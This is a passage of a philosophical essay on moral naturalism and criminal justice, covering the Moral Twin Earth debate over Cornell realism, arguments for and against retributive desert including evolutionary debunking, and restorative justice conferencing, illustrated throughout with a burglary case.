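Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong think morality evolved to coordinate the interests of people who depend on one another and to shape character and ideals of a worthwhile life. Human nature limits how it can do this, because a system of norms that ignored people's needs for such things as security, friendship and reciprocity would fail. Evidence from psychology, history and anthropology can therefore count against a practice. They add that this evidence may take time to appear, because slavery or racism can seem harmless for a while and damage human relations later.

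They do not expect such evidence to yield a complete set of norms, and they say no important moral philosopher has thought that gathering all the descriptive truths would be enough. In *What Is the Nature of Morality?*, a reply to critics, Flanagan, Sarkissian and Wong compare a Confucian community that gives priority to social harmony with one that gives priority to individual rights and autonomy. Both moralities can coordinate their members' needs and interests, but each has to exclude options that the other accepts, because a morality that allowed everything would give no guidance. The authors conclude that some moral claims are true only relative to one of these moralities, a position they call pluralistic relativism.

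If these communities had to deal with the burglar, the one that values harmony might prefer the meeting, which could restore relations between him and his neighbours. The one that values autonomy might prefer supervised release, or prison if it took autonomy to mean that people should answer for their choices. A study of how the communities function could show that one of these responses works badly, but not which community has its priorities right.

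Naturalists who agree about the human mind can also disagree about blame. Flanagan and colleagues deny that free will exists, because they think the mind contains no separate faculty of will and nobody acts as an uncaused cause. Similar doubts led Pereboom and Caruso to their quarantine proposal, but Flanagan and colleagues keep practices of praise and blame because people still deliberate, respond to reasons and act voluntarily.

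### Two communities and one word

If the harmony community and the autonomy community each use the word "just" for whatever their own morality recommends, they may not actually be disagreeing. In 1991, the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this problem into an argument against Cornell realism.

Their target was Boyd's explanation of how moral words get their meaning. He adapted the causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam had developed for names and for words such as "water". People were talking about H2O long before they knew any chemistry, because H2O was the stuff in their rivers and wells. Boyd thought that "good" likewise refers to whatever property regulates people's use of the word. Roughly, this means that their contact with the property tends to make what they say about it more accurate over time. They can still be seriously mistaken about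 it, just as biologists before Darwin were talking about species even though they had false religious beliefs about them. The theory also allows goodness to be a natural property without being so by definition, which is how Boyd avoided Moore's open question argument.

Putnam had illustrated the theory with a planet called Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different chemical, XYZ, instead of H2O. The inhabitants call XYZ "water", but their word does not mean what ours does. If a visitor from Earth says "water is H2O" and an inhabitant denies it, both are right, and once they learn the chemistry they have nothing left to argue about.

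Horgan and Timmons imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "right" to guide action and to praise and blame, as people do on Earth, but where a different property regulates the word. Brogaard and Slote describe a version in which Earth follows Bentham's hedonism and Twin Earth follows Kant. A dictator will shoot ten people unless a bystander shoots one of them. The visitor from Earth thinks the bystander should shoot, and the inhabitant of Twin Earth thinks that would be wrong. The argument runs in the same way for "just" in sentencing:

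1. In two communities, judges use "just" to approve of sentences, to criticise one another's decisions and to decide what to order.
2. In the desert community, the proportion between hardship and wrongdoing regulates the use of the word. In the welfare community, the total effect on people's lives does.
3. On the causal theory, the word therefore refers to different properties in the two communities.
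4. So a desert judge who says "three years is just" and a welfare judge who says "three years is not just" can both be right. They are talking past each other, like two people who argue about whether a friend said to meet at the bank when one means a river bank and the other a building.
5. But the judges do disagree, and they would still disagree after learning how their words came to have different uses.
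6. So the causal theory is false of "just".

The argument does not need another planet because, as Brink pointed out, the two speakers could come from countries on Earth with different moral traditions. Cornell realism would then become a kind of relativism, which is a serious problem for a theory its defenders intended as moral realism. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* reports that Horgan and Timmons think the argument undermines "virtually any metaphysically naturalist version of moral realism".

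### Do the judges disagree?

Boyd could question the second step. He thought that people recognise a word in another language as moral partly because its speakers use it to discuss human goods and harms, and that basic facts of evolution and psychology ensure that human needs influence such words everywhere. If he is right, well-being helps to regulate "just" in the desert community too, even if its judges never mention it. Pekka Väyrynen argues in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that the thought experiment never threatened Boyd's theory, which requires more than a causal link between a word and a property. The link must also help speakers learn about the property, and the original Moral Twin Earth story does not meet that condition. But if Boyd's reply means that the desert judges have been talking about welfare all along, the claim that they are mistaken rests on a theory of meaning,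 and a retributivist has little reason to accept it.

Other critics attack the fifth step. Jorn Sonderholm argued that people's intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons replied to him in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. However, the intuition is stronger for sentencing than for distant planets. If the two judges sat on the same court, they would still have to agree on an order after learning the history of their words.

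Three replies try to explain why the judges disagree.

According to the conceptual role reply, which Eklund raised about "deserved", "just" refers to the same property in both communities because it plays the same role in deliberation. Brink's version is that people who make moral judgements intend to pick out whatever properties matter in justifying characters, actions and institutions to one another. The two judges then have rival conceptions of one shared concept, and it is difficult to say what makes one conception correct. Brink appealed to the beliefs people would hold in a state much like Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Brogaard and Slote object that this makes moral truth depend on what someone would believe in ideal conditions, which is hardly realism. The two judges might also reach that state and still disagree.

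The philosopher David Lewis suggested that some properties are better candidates for reference than others because they mark real divisions in the world, an idea known as reference magnetism. A physicist's word "electron" refers to electrons partly because no equally natural property lies nearby. Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson have applied the idea to Moral Twin Earth. If justice is a natural property in this sense, the word can refer to it in both communities even though they apply it to different criminal sentences. This would preserve both the disagreement and moral realism, but it requires a reason to think that moral properties are natural in this sense. Even if justice is, people would still need to discover whether it is closer to desert or to welfare, and nobody has a method for that comparable to those physicists use to study electrons.

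A third explanation allows "just" to have two meanings. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell argue that people often use a word to dispute how others should use it. Two sports fans may agree about everything a racehorse has done and still argue over whether it is an "athlete", because being called one brings recognition. The judges could be doing the same with "just", a word that influences whom courts send to prison. In that case they still disagree, since they want the courts to follow incompatible standards. But they no longer disagree about one property, and they still face Clarke-Doane's question of which standard to use.

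The third account best fits what the judges are known to share, which is a decision to make and a word that can influence it. This account does not rule out a shared property that one of them has misdescribed, but their disagreement alone does not show that such a property exists.

Suppose, finally, that the judges agree on everything that science could establish, including where anger at wrongdoers comes from and what each sentence would do to the burglar and the owner. Neither believes in God or an immaterial soul, and neither has overlooked any evidence. The desert judge still thinks that hardship is a fitting response to what the burglar did, while the welfare judge thinks that his hardship is bad and needs a benefit to outweigh it. On Boyd's sample theory and on Railton's, the desert judge is mistaken. Westermarck would deny that either judge's principle is objectively true, and Flanagan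 and colleagues would ask which morality each of them was judging from.

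## Retributive justice and the idea of desert

A judge who says that a burglar deserves three years in prison could mean that his guilt is a reason to send him there. Philosophers call this view positive retributivism, and the desert principle is a strong version of it. Or she could mean only that his guilt permits a sentence of up to three years if the court has some other reason to impose one, such as deterring burglars. This view is called negative retributivism.

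### Two islands

Courts usually have several reasons to punish someone, so it is hard to tell from their sentences which reason they think justifies the punishment. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant described a case that separates these reasons. The people of an island agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world while one murderer is still in prison. Kant thought they would first have to execute him, "so that each has done to him what his deeds deserve". Otherwise, he thought, "bloodguilt" would cling to the people, because they would have collaborated in the injustice.

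Suppose an island community is holding a murderer who is now too frail to hurt anyone, and nobody elsewhere will ever hear what happened to him. A positive retributivist thinks the reason to punish him is as strong as it was on the day of the murder. A negative retributivist thinks that a proportionate punishment would not wrong him, but that the islanders have nothing to gain from it and should let him go. A consequentialist would also let him go. Negative retributivists and consequentialists disagree about a case H. J. McCloskey invented in 1957, in which a sheriff can prevent a riot only by framing an innocent man. A negative retributivist can refuse to frame him without knowing how much harm the riot would do, which a consequentialist has to consider.

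In *The Symbol of Justice*, Thomason tries to make sense of the bloodguilt in Kant's island example, which has long embarrassed his admirers. Kant mentions bloodguilt in three other places, and in some of them he describes people who feel so strongly that a killing demands vengeance that they would let the killer's innocent descendants suffer for it. Thomason concludes that Kant did not believe bloodguilt was a real stain, and that it symbolizes how people experience the demands of justice, in particular the conviction that harm should follow wickedness. If so, the island passage expresses the retributive conviction vividly but does not argue for it, and it gives a reader who would free the murderer no new reason to change her mind.

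The death penalty also confuses the question, because someone may think that a murderer deserves punishment and still oppose all executions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) avoids this problem with a case that draws on the American legal philosopher Michael Moore. In this case, a convicted rapist has since had an illness that leaves him unable to attack anyone. The judge can send him to the tropical island where he has always wanted to live, on condition that he regularly poses in prison clothes for films that will deter other people. Many people feel that he should get something worse, even if nobody ever discovers the trick. But some of them may object only to rewarding a rapist with the life he wanted, without thinking that his suffering would be good in itself.

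Both cases also assume that the prison already exists. Creating a prison system is much harder to justify by desert alone. American states spent over $51 billion on corrections in 2015, courts convict some innocent people, and prisoners' families suffer as well. According to the encyclopedia entry, it is implausible that giving wrongdoers what they deserve could justify all this without a large reduction in crime. Most positive retributivists accept that other considerations can outweigh desert, and would spare one guilty person if that let the state punish two others who deserved it equally.

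Negative retributivism avoids these difficulties, which is one reason it appeals to people who hold mixed theories, but it is hard to state without contradiction. If three years is the most that the burglar deserves, then he does deserve three years, and people normally have some reason to give others what they deserve. A negative retributivist can avoid the contradiction by appealing to rights instead of desert. By breaking in, the burglar forfeits his right not to undergo a proportionate punishment, and any reason to punish him must come from elsewhere. But then it is unclear why the gravity of his wrong should determine how much he forfeits, unless graver wrongs deserve more punishment.

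### Advantage and debt

A positive retributivist has to explain why wrongdoing calls for hardship and why the state should impose it. If both claims followed from a more basic moral claim, the desert principle would be a conclusion rather than an axiom.

Herbert Morris tried in 1968 to derive desert from fairness, and Jeffrie Murphy defended a similar view a few years later. On this view, everyone benefits when other people obey the law, and the benefit depends on each person accepting the burden of self-restraint. A burglar is safe in his own home because other people restrain themselves. When he breaks into someone else's house, he keeps that benefit but drops the burden, which gives him an unfair advantage over everyone who obeys the law. Punishment removes the advantage by imposing a burden on him. The state is the right body to impose it because it guarantees the law on which everyone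 relies.

The usual objection to Morris's theory is that it misdescribes the crime. The burglar wronged the owner by injuring him, and his unfairness to law-abiding strangers seems minor by comparison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Dagger replied that a crime can both wrong its victim and be a case of free riding on society. But on Morris's theory only the free riding explains the punishment, so only the free riding can determine how severe it should be. A fraudster may gain a far greater advantage than a man who kills someone in a rage, yet most people think the killer deserves more punishment. Michael Davis proposed measuring the advantage by what a licence to commit the crime would fetch at auction, but Russ Shafer-Landau found this no more plausible. The theory also has trouble justifying the punishment of someone who has just arrived from a failed state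 and attacks a person before receiving any benefit from the law.

Daniel McDermott's 2001 account has the advantage of beginning with the victim. The burglar owes the owner compensation for her injuries and anything he broke, but compensation would not be enough, because he has also violated her rights. McDermott thinks the burglar has thereby taken a moral good from her as well as material ones, and that punishment settles this moral debt by denying him the good he took. This fits the common feeling that a thief who returns the money has not put things right. But it is hard to say what the moral good is, how the burglar could have acquired it, and how his three years in a cell would make things right for her.

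The American philosopher Jean Hampton suggested an account of what the victim loses. She held that a wrongdoer treats his victim as an inferior whom he may use for his own purposes, and that punishment defeats him to reaffirm that she is his equal. But the owner is already the burglar's equal, and if he thinks otherwise he is mistaken. A court could correct him by condemning the burglary and ordering him to compensate her. Hampton's defenders can answer that actions are more convincing than words and that some punishment may be necessary to show that the court means it. Even then, this would not explain why worse wrongs should be punished more severely.

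### Guilt and anger

Moore thinks the better defence of desert is that it fits moral judgements people already make. He imagines that he has committed a horrible violent crime, and hopes that he would feel "guilty unto death" and welcome his punishment. He thinks it would be elitist and condescending to judge other people differently. Other retributivists begin with the anger that victims and bystanders feel, which typically includes a desire to see the wrongdoer suffer.

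Critics reply that a person may demand things of herself that others have no right to demand of her. Someone who feels she ought to give away her savings after causing an accident has not shown that her neighbours may take them. It is also unclear why guilt would not be enough, since a person who feels guilty unto death is already suffering a great deal. Similarly, the owner may be right to be angry at the burglar and also right to resist the urge to hit back. Retributivists answer that well-directed anger focuses attention on the wrong and conveys how seriously people take it, which respects both victim and offender. This defends anger and blame well, but it leaves open whether anyone should satisfy the desire for suffering that comes with them.

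By 2007 Murphy had come to distrust his enthusiasm for retributive justice. He wrote that it may have come in part from a petty, bookkeeping cast of mind, which he described with Nietzsche's phrase "a soul that squints". He suspected that a kinder and less angry person would have found the theory less appealing. His confession weakens Moore's argument, which depends on trusting the reactions of a morally serious person, but it does not refute retributivism.

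### Why words might not be enough

According to the British philosopher Antony Duff, punishment communicates the censure that offenders deserve. In his view, crimes are public wrongs because they violate values that the whole political community shares, so the state is the right body to condemn them. Almost everyone agrees that it is appropriate to condemn wrongdoing. But a court can condemn a burglar by convicting him, and the judge can explain in public why his act was wrong. The community could also use purely symbolic punishments. Duff therefore has to explain why it should add prison or any other form of what philosophers call hard treatment.

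Duff answers that censure aims to persuade the offender to recognise his wrong, repent, reform, and make apologetic reparation to those he wronged. Hard treatment serves as a secular penance. It keeps a burglar's attention on what he did, when he might prefer to forget it, and lets him apologise through something more burdensome than words. The theory remains retributive because it does not make punishment depend on success in reforming people, and an offender who stays unmoved still deserves the attempt to persuade him.

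The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on legal punishment sets out several objections. An apology has little value unless the person offers it voluntarily, which a prisoner cannot easily do. A liberal state should perhaps leave its citizens' consciences alone, and it must respect an offender's freedom to remain unpersuaded. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard add that hard treatment may interfere with the message, because condemnation that stigmatises offenders can alienate them from the community whose values they are meant to accept again.

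Another possible answer is that words alone would not convey how serious the wrong was. A judge who denounced a brutal attack and then sent the attacker home might seem not to mean it. But this probably depends on what people are used to. In a society that marked grave crimes with a solemn public ceremony, the ceremony might be enough. And if the case for prison is that it conveys the message more effectively, the argument looks like the kind of consequentialism that retributivists reject.

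Andrew von Hirsch, another defender of censure, gives hard treatment a more modest purpose. Censure reminds people of their moral reasons to obey the law, and hard treatment adds a self-interested reason for those of us who sometimes need one. However, people may notice only the threat. Von Hirsch's view also implies that the burglar deserves condemnation, but that the hardship of his sentence must be justified largely by preventing crime. This departs substantially from the desert principle, which says that wrongdoers deserve the hardship itself.

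The idea of censure at least helps to explain proportionality. If a sentence expresses how wrong an act was, a court that punished shoplifting more severely than burglary would be saying something false. Philosophers call this kind of proportionality, which concerns how sentences compare with one another, ordinal proportionality. It does not determine how severe sentences should be overall, because a country could halve every sentence and keep the same ranking.

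### Causes that nobody controls

Pereboom and Caruso, who compare the confinement of dangerous offenders to quarantine, deny that anyone deserves hardship at all. More exactly, they reject basic desert, which *Reactivity in Charge*, an essay on the philosopher John Martin Fischer, explains as the fundamental appropriateness of blame or punishment for wrongdoing apart from any future benefit. Their kind of argument runs roughly as follows:

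1. A person deserves to suffer for a wrong, apart from any good that his suffering would do, only if he had a strong kind of control over it.
2. Everything a person does results from earlier causes, from luck or from chance.
3. Nobody has a strong enough kind of control over actions that come about in this way.
4. So nobody deserves to suffer for a wrong.

The burglar did not choose his temperament or his childhood, and these affected how he deliberated on the night of the burglary. Even if he could have tried harder to resist, how hard he tried also had causes. A random event in his brain would not make him more deserving of punishment, since he would have had no more control over it than over a determined one. The argument requires only that people are part of the physical world, which is why it appeals to naturalists. Einstein rejected retribution for a similar reason.

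Compatibilists deny the third premise and think that people can have free will and responsibility even if every action has a cause. They point out that most adults can weigh reasons for and against an action and choose accordingly, which a falling tree cannot do and a small child can do only to a lesser degree. On their view, that ability is the control that responsibility requires. The burglar had it if he knew he could turn back and would have done so on seeing a police car. Sceptics answer that this only describes how the causes worked, and that responsibility is an illusion even in normal adults.

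The disagreement is partly about how much control desert requires. The burglar's ability to respond to reasons seems enough for it to make sense to ask him to explain himself, criticise him and expect him to make amends. It is less obviously enough to make his suffering good when it helps nobody. Someone could therefore consistently hold that deserved censure is compatible with determinism while doubting that anyone deserves hardship.

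Retributivists also argue that abandoning desert would be dangerous. Without it, they say, the innocent would be safe from punishment only when punishing them was not useful. Morris and Hegel went further and argued that wrongdoers have a right to punishment, meaning a right to be treated as responsible people rather than as sick people or dangerous animals. These are serious reasons to want people to be responsible, but they are not evidence that people are. A sceptic can also protect the innocent through another principle, such as a right to liberty.

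### Where retributive feelings come from

Another naturalistic attack targets the evidence for the desert principle. If philosophers cannot derive the principle from anything more basic, their main reason to believe it is that it seems true, especially when they think about terrible crimes. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer argue that evolution explains why it seems true, and that this explanation discredits it.

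Greene's chapter *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* presents much of the psychological evidence. In one experiment, Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov told people about a company whose flu vaccine had killed a child. In one version, a fine would lead the company to make a safer vaccine, and in another it would make the company stop producing a vaccine that did more good than harm. Most participants said the fine should be the same in both. In research by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, average ratings of how outrageous a company's conduct was correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with average ratings of how severely to punish it. Kevin Carlsmith and colleagues found that people ignored how hard a crime was to detect, although a deterrent penalty should be higher when criminals are unlikely to get caught. Participants who were told to think about deterrence simply raised every sentence.

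Greene concluded that people mostly punish out of anger and for its own sake, whatever reasons they give when someone asks them in the abstract. With an evolutionary premise added, the argument against desert is:

1. People believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer because anger makes it seem so.
2. Humans evolved this anger because punishing cheats stabilised cooperation, which helped people to pass on their genes.
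3. They would have evolved it whether or not wrongdoers deserve to suffer.
4. So the fact that wrongdoers seem to deserve suffering is no evidence that they do.
5. The belief has no other adequate support.
6. So people have no good reason to hold it.

Even if every premise of the evolutionary debunking argument is true, wrongdoers might still deserve to suffer. Faul (2025), in *Retributive Emotions and Retributive Intuitions*, illustrates this with an example. You seem to see a flying saucer, and a friend tells you that you took a pill this morning that makes people see one at exactly ten o'clock. It is now ten. You should stop trusting your eyes, but a saucer could still be there by coincidence. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, makes the same point and adds that the argument presupposes objective moral truths that our evolved attitudes could fail to match. If what a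 wrongdoer deserves depended on people's attitudes, the evolution of those attitudes would help to explain why he deserves it, and would not count against it.

Kahane's most influential objection is that the evolutionary argument would discredit far more than retribution. Animals that did not mind pain would have been less likely to survive, so humans would have come to believe that pain is bad whether or not it is. Consequentialists rely on that belief at least as much as retributivists rely on desert. Kelby Mason raised the same difficulty. If Kahane and Mason are right, Greene and Singer cannot use evolution to discredit Kantian ethics without also discrediting Bentham's utilitarianism.

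This reply puts desert and welfare on an equal footing only if the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer and the belief that pain is bad are equally easy to explain away. Bramble denies that evolution so easily discredits the belief about pain. The two beliefs do seem to differ, since a person with a burnt hand apparently learns what is bad about pain by feeling it, while feeling angry at someone does not teach a person that the other ought to suffer.

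### A narrower argument about anger

Wiegman (2017), in *The Evolution of Retribution*, tries to repair the argument so that it applies only to retributive theories. He relies partly on an experiment in which Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put strangers into groups of four and gave each of them 20 units of money. Each unit contributed to a common project returned 0.4 units to every member, so the group did best if everyone contributed, but each player did best by keeping everything. In the sixth round, 59 per cent contributed nothing, but when players could pay to reduce one another's earnings, 39 per cent contributed everything. They punished as often in the final round as before, although there was no later round in which anyone could benefit, and they reported more anger at people who had contributed much less than the rest.

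Wiegman infers that anger reacts to what someone has done, without calculating what punishment will achieve, and that humans may have evolved it because this reaction is beneficial over time. He compares people to a robot Pinocchio, whose maker, Geppetto, foresees that bullies will pick on him and gives him an urge to resist them even when it hurts him, because they will eventually leave him alone. Pinocchio comes to believe that resistance is valuable whatever its results. If he learns why he has the urge, he should give up that belief, though he might sensibly go on resisting. Similarly, people who learn that retributive anger evolved because of its results should not take it as a sign that punishment is valuable apart from its results, though they might still have good reason to punish roughly as their anger inclines them to.

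Wiegman thinks the belief that pain is bad holds up, because biological goods such as survival may be part of what makes a life go well. But deterrence is an effect of punishment, so it cannot be part of the value punishment supposedly has regardless of its effects.

Faul objects that the tendency to value friends presumably also evolved because friends were useful. By Wiegman's reasoning, people should then stop believing that friendship is valuable in itself, and eventually stop believing that anything is. Wiegman could answer that friendship, like survival, may be part of a good life, but he would have to explain why justice could not be part of one too.

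Faul also denies that retributive intuitions depend on anger. Faul compares two worlds with equal amounts of happiness and suffering. In one, good people suffer and cruel people are happy, and in the other it is the reverse. The second world seems better, and a person can judge this calmly. Faul takes this as support for retributivism, but a weaker view could also explain the judgment. Someone may think that the suffering of cruel people is bad, but less bad than the suffering of good people. This implies that the second world is better, but it gives no reason to make anyone suffer. The example also concerns whole lives, not what a court should do about a particular crime.

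The psychological premises are weaker than Greene's confident summary suggests. In *The Problems of Empirically-Informed Arguments for and against Retributivism*, Zisman and Rehren argue that there are serious gaps between the findings and the claims that philosophers on both sides use them to support. Faul reports their view that few studies directly test whether anger causes retributive punishment, since many measure only whether the two occur together. Greene's theory also predicts that people become less retributive when they think carefully, but participants told to do so in Zisman and Rehren's own experiment did not.

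*Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* (2026) also complicates the evolutionary premise. It reports four experiments with 74 Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia and 600 Americans. Participants wanted wrongdoers to compensate victims with the same kind of thing they had lost, and they wanted harsher punishment when the victim had suffered more, even if the wrongdoer had gained no more. They also wanted penalties beyond compensation, and larger ones for repeated or intentional offences. The researchers think that retributive feelings serve to restore a mutually beneficial relationship by compensating the victim and deterring the wrongdoer. If they are right, deterrence alone is too simple an explanation of why the feelings evolved. This does little to support retributivism, however, because feelings that evolved to restore relationships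 are no better evidence that suffering is good in itself than feelings that evolved to deter.

Gibson (2026) argues that judgements of blame and desert also helped people choose partners, and that even the earliest ones probably took intentions into account. Someone choosing a hunting companion needs to know whether the last one kept the meat by mistake or on purpose. If this is right, evolution favoured accuracy about intentions, which are one part of blame. The owner's judgement that the burglar meant to hurt her could then be quite trustworthy, even if her feeling that he ought to suffer for it is not.

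### What a naturalist can still claim for desert

A naturalist can still hold that the burglar deserves hardship. The burglar's choice, the owner's injury and the misery of prison are all natural events, and one can claim that the misery would be a fitting response to the choice without referring to a soul. The claim also does not require indifference to the burglar. Dahan Katz argues that retribution and concern for human welfare are complementary and may even have the same normative basis. A judge could therefore think that the burglar deserves prison and also insist that the prison be decent.

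She would still have to answer Hart, who called retribution "a mysterious piece of moral alchemy" that turns two evils, wickedness and suffering, into a good. Leo Zaibert replies, and Faul agrees, that a whole can be worth more than its parts. The notes of a symphony, for example, are worth little separately but can be worth a great deal together. Grief is a closer comparison, since it is painful and yet seems a good response to a death. These examples show that the desert principle is coherent. But grief, unlike punishment, is not usually imposed by someone else, and the comparison with music will not persuade a person who sees no value in the combination of a crime and its punishment.

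How much more the judge can claim depends on her view of moral truth. If she thinks, as Prinz does, that moral claims are true relative to people's emotional dispositions, the evolutionary argument does not undermine her principle, because the burglar still deserves hardship relative to people like her, wherever their anger came from. But then she has no grounds for saying that the welfare judge, who does not share her reaction, is wrong. If she is a moral realist, she can say that the welfare judge is wrong, but she needs a reason to trust her intuition over her colleague's. A theory that derived desert from something both judges accept would give her one. So far, the theories have come closest to doing that for censure.

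## Restorative justice and the idea of repair

After a judge condemns a burglary, the owner of the house may still be as frightened as before. Supporters of restorative justice think the response to a crime should begin with the victim. Here they would ask how the burglary harmed the owner and what the burglar could do to repair that harm, and they would want both people to help decide.

### Christie, Zehr and Braithwaite

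The restorative justice movement owes much to the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie. In *Conflicts as Property*, Christie (1977) treated a conflict as something valuable that belongs to the people in it, and complained that professionals take it from them. He returned to the idea in *Participatory justice*, a chapter of his 1981 book *Limits to Pain*. He wrote that a victim loses first to the offender and then to the state, which shuts her out of her own case, and that everyone else loses a chance to argue about how wrong the offender was. Lawyers learn in training which facts are relevant, but the parties to a theft might think it matters that the thief was small and the house was big, or that his wife had just left him. Christie wanted courts to consider first what the offender could do for the victim, then what the neighbourhood could do, and only then what the state could do.

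"Conflict" is an odd word for a burglary, though. Two feuding neighbours may do best to stop accusing each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that treating a husband's beatings as a conflict for the couple to resolve would betray his wife. Someone can share Christie's complaint and still want criminal trials, as long as victims and offenders have a larger part in them.

The American criminologist Howard Zehr avoided this difficulty. In *Changing Lenses* (1990), he described crime as a violation of people and relationships that creates an obligation to put things right. Like the repair principle, this description includes a wrongdoer and someone to whom he owes something.

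The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite offered a theory of why repair might also reduce crime. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), he argued that shaming people as bad people drives them towards others who break the law. He thought shaming works better when it condemns the act, comes from people the offender respects, and ends with them accepting him back. This is one reason restorative meetings usually include the offender's family.

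### A conference, step by step

"Restorative justice" is a loose label. People apply it to court-ordered community service and to mediation in which the victim and the offender never sit in the same room. The practice that researchers have tested most carefully is the conference, a planned meeting face to face. New Zealand made one version, the family group conference of Maori tradition, its main way of dealing with juvenile crime in 1989. Strang, Sherman and colleagues (2013), in *Restorative Justice Conferencing (RJC) Using Face-to-Face Meetings of Offenders and Victims*, describe a standard procedure, which would go roughly like this for the burglar:

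1. He accepts responsibility for the crime. A trained facilitator, most often a police officer, talks to him and to the owner separately, explains what a conference is and asks whether they consent to one.
2. The facilitator picks a time that suits the owner. Everyone sits in a circle in a room with a closed door, perhaps at a police station or a school. He might bring his mother, and the owner might bring her brother. The facilitator introduces them all by their emotional connection to the crime.
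3. The burglar describes what he did.
4. The owner describes the harm it caused, and the others add to this.
5. The facilitator asks everyone, including the burglar, how he might repair the harm. They usually reach a consensus.
6. While the others have refreshments, the facilitator writes up the agreement. The burglar signs it, and the facilitator files it with a court or a police unit that can encourage him to keep it.

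All this takes between one and three hours, sometimes longer. If the burglar breaks the agreement, the consequences depend on when the conference takes place. The Make-it-Right programme in San Francisco, for teenagers who would otherwise face felony charges, holds its conferences before any charge. According to *The Impacts of the Make-it-Right Program on Recidivism* (Shem-Tov, Raphael and Skog, 2022), prosecutors never file charges against those who keep their agreements, and they prosecute the rest in the ordinary way. Elsewhere the conference follows a guilty plea, and a judge still passes sentence.

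Braithwaite generalised this into a pyramid of responses. The state should try restorative justice first, turn to deterrence if that fails, and confine only the people whom neither stops. Most conferences therefore take place under threat of ordinary punishment, so the burglar's consent is less free than it looks.

### Harm, relationships and money

"Repair" can refer to a harm, a relationship or a financial loss. The burglar injured the owner and left her afraid. He can pay the bills, and he can perhaps reduce her fear by letting her see who he is. It is less clear what relationship he could repair, since they were strangers. At most he could restore the ordinary trust that lets people in the same town pass one another without alarm.

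Restitution theorists focus on the victim's loss. Randy Barnett, an American legal theorist, proposed in 1977 that restitution should replace punishment, with offenders working off what they owe if they cannot pay. The philosopher David Boonin defended a similar view in *The Problem of Punishment* (2008). On this view, the state would force a burglar to compensate the owner, and he would presumably resent it, but it would not be punishment because the burden would be a side effect, as it is with taxes. If he enjoyed the work, the owner would be no worse off. The theory does not require a meeting, an apology or the owner's opinion, so it drops the part of the repair principle that gives the people affected a say.

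One objection is that most burglars are too poor to compensate their victims. Christie answered that courts already punish poor people by taking their time, and that they take a young thief's time more readily than his bike. He suggested that the offender could spend that time working for the victim, for instance gardening or washing her car ten Sundays in a row.

A harder objection to restitution is that a rich burglar could repay the owner in full and regard the money as the price of an evening's entertainment. Most people would think he still owed the owner something. Victims seem to agree, since in two trials of conferencing in Canberra almost 90 per cent of them wanted an apology, while fewer than half wanted money. A restitution theorist can reply that an apology is worth having only if the offender means it, so the state should confine itself to what it can enforce.

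### Four changes to the case

If the owner refuses to meet the burglar, he still owes her repair, but she will not help decide what it should be. Make-it-Right can bring in a surrogate, who may teach him something about burglary but is not the person he injured. Or a court can fix the compensation, but then the repair order begins to look like a criminal sentence.

A victim's refusal may not be final. *RJ Week* (2026), published by Why Me?, a British charity that promotes restorative justice, includes an account by Sheldon, whom a seventeen-year-old threatened with a knife in a park. Sheldon turned down a meeting when the police offered one, but later agreed because the fear had become unbearable. Sheldon is an ambassador for the charity, so the account doesn't show how often victims change their minds. Relying on victims' consent may also be unfair to offenders. If two men commit identical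 burglaries and only one of the victims agrees to a meeting, one man may end up working in his victim's garden and the other in prison. A supporter of repair can say that different people are owed different things, but a retributivist will object that the penalties are unequal for equal wrongs.

A burglar who feels no remorse can still repair much of the harm he caused. He has to accept responsibility before a conference can take place, but he can mend a door without being sorry. Victims already have some doubt about whether burglars are sorry: in a London trial with adult burglars, 96 per cent of the victims in the conference group received an apology and 57 per cent thought it sincere. Anyone who thinks that the relationship matters most will find an unrepentant burglar's repair incomplete, and will have no way to compel remorse.

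The repair principle faces a harder problem if the owner dies. Jacob Dunne killed James Hodgkinson with a single punch and later met his parents. In Why Me?'s *Held to account* (2026), Dunne credits the process with motivating him to change his life. He owed the parents something for the loss of their son, but nobody could receive what he owed to James. Christie reports the Dutch criminologist Herman Bianchi's description of medieval sanctuaries, where a killer could shelter while his representatives negotiated with the victim's. If he promised 1,000 guilders, he became a debtor instead of a killer, and if he could not pay, the parties might lower the sum. This could prevent a feud, though it hardly repaired the killing. If the dead owner had no family or friends, the burglar would owe repair to nobody, unless the community also counts as wronged. Someone would then have to speak for the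 community, most obviously a court.

The parties might also agree on something extreme. The owner could ask the burglar to give up every weekend for the next ten years, and he might accept out of guilt or fear of prosecution. Or she might forgive him and ask for nothing while her neighbours are still afraid. Christie expected few abuses, because many crimes take place between equals and the discussion would be public. But making the discussion public does not establish what the limits should be.

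In 1998 a New Zealand court had to decide how far a victim's wishes should determine a sentence. A man named Clotworthy had stabbed another man. The victim met him and preferred money for surgery on his scars to a prison sentence. The trial judge suspended the prison term and ordered the payment. The Court of Appeal sent Clotworthy to prison for three years and reduced the payment, reasoning that the public also had an interest in the sentence. The principle of repair does not supply a limit on the victim's wishes, whether or not the appeal judges chose the right one. An upper limit on what the victim may ask has to come from the offender's liberty or from what he deserves, and a lower limit from what he deserves or from the welfare of other people.

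### Is restoration the opposite of retribution?

Zehr's early work presented retributive and restorative justice as opposites. He later withdrew the contrast, and several philosophers think it was always a mistake. Antony Duff, who defends punishment as communication, and Lucy Allais, who has written about South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, both argue that a crime leaves a wrong to repair as well as a harm.

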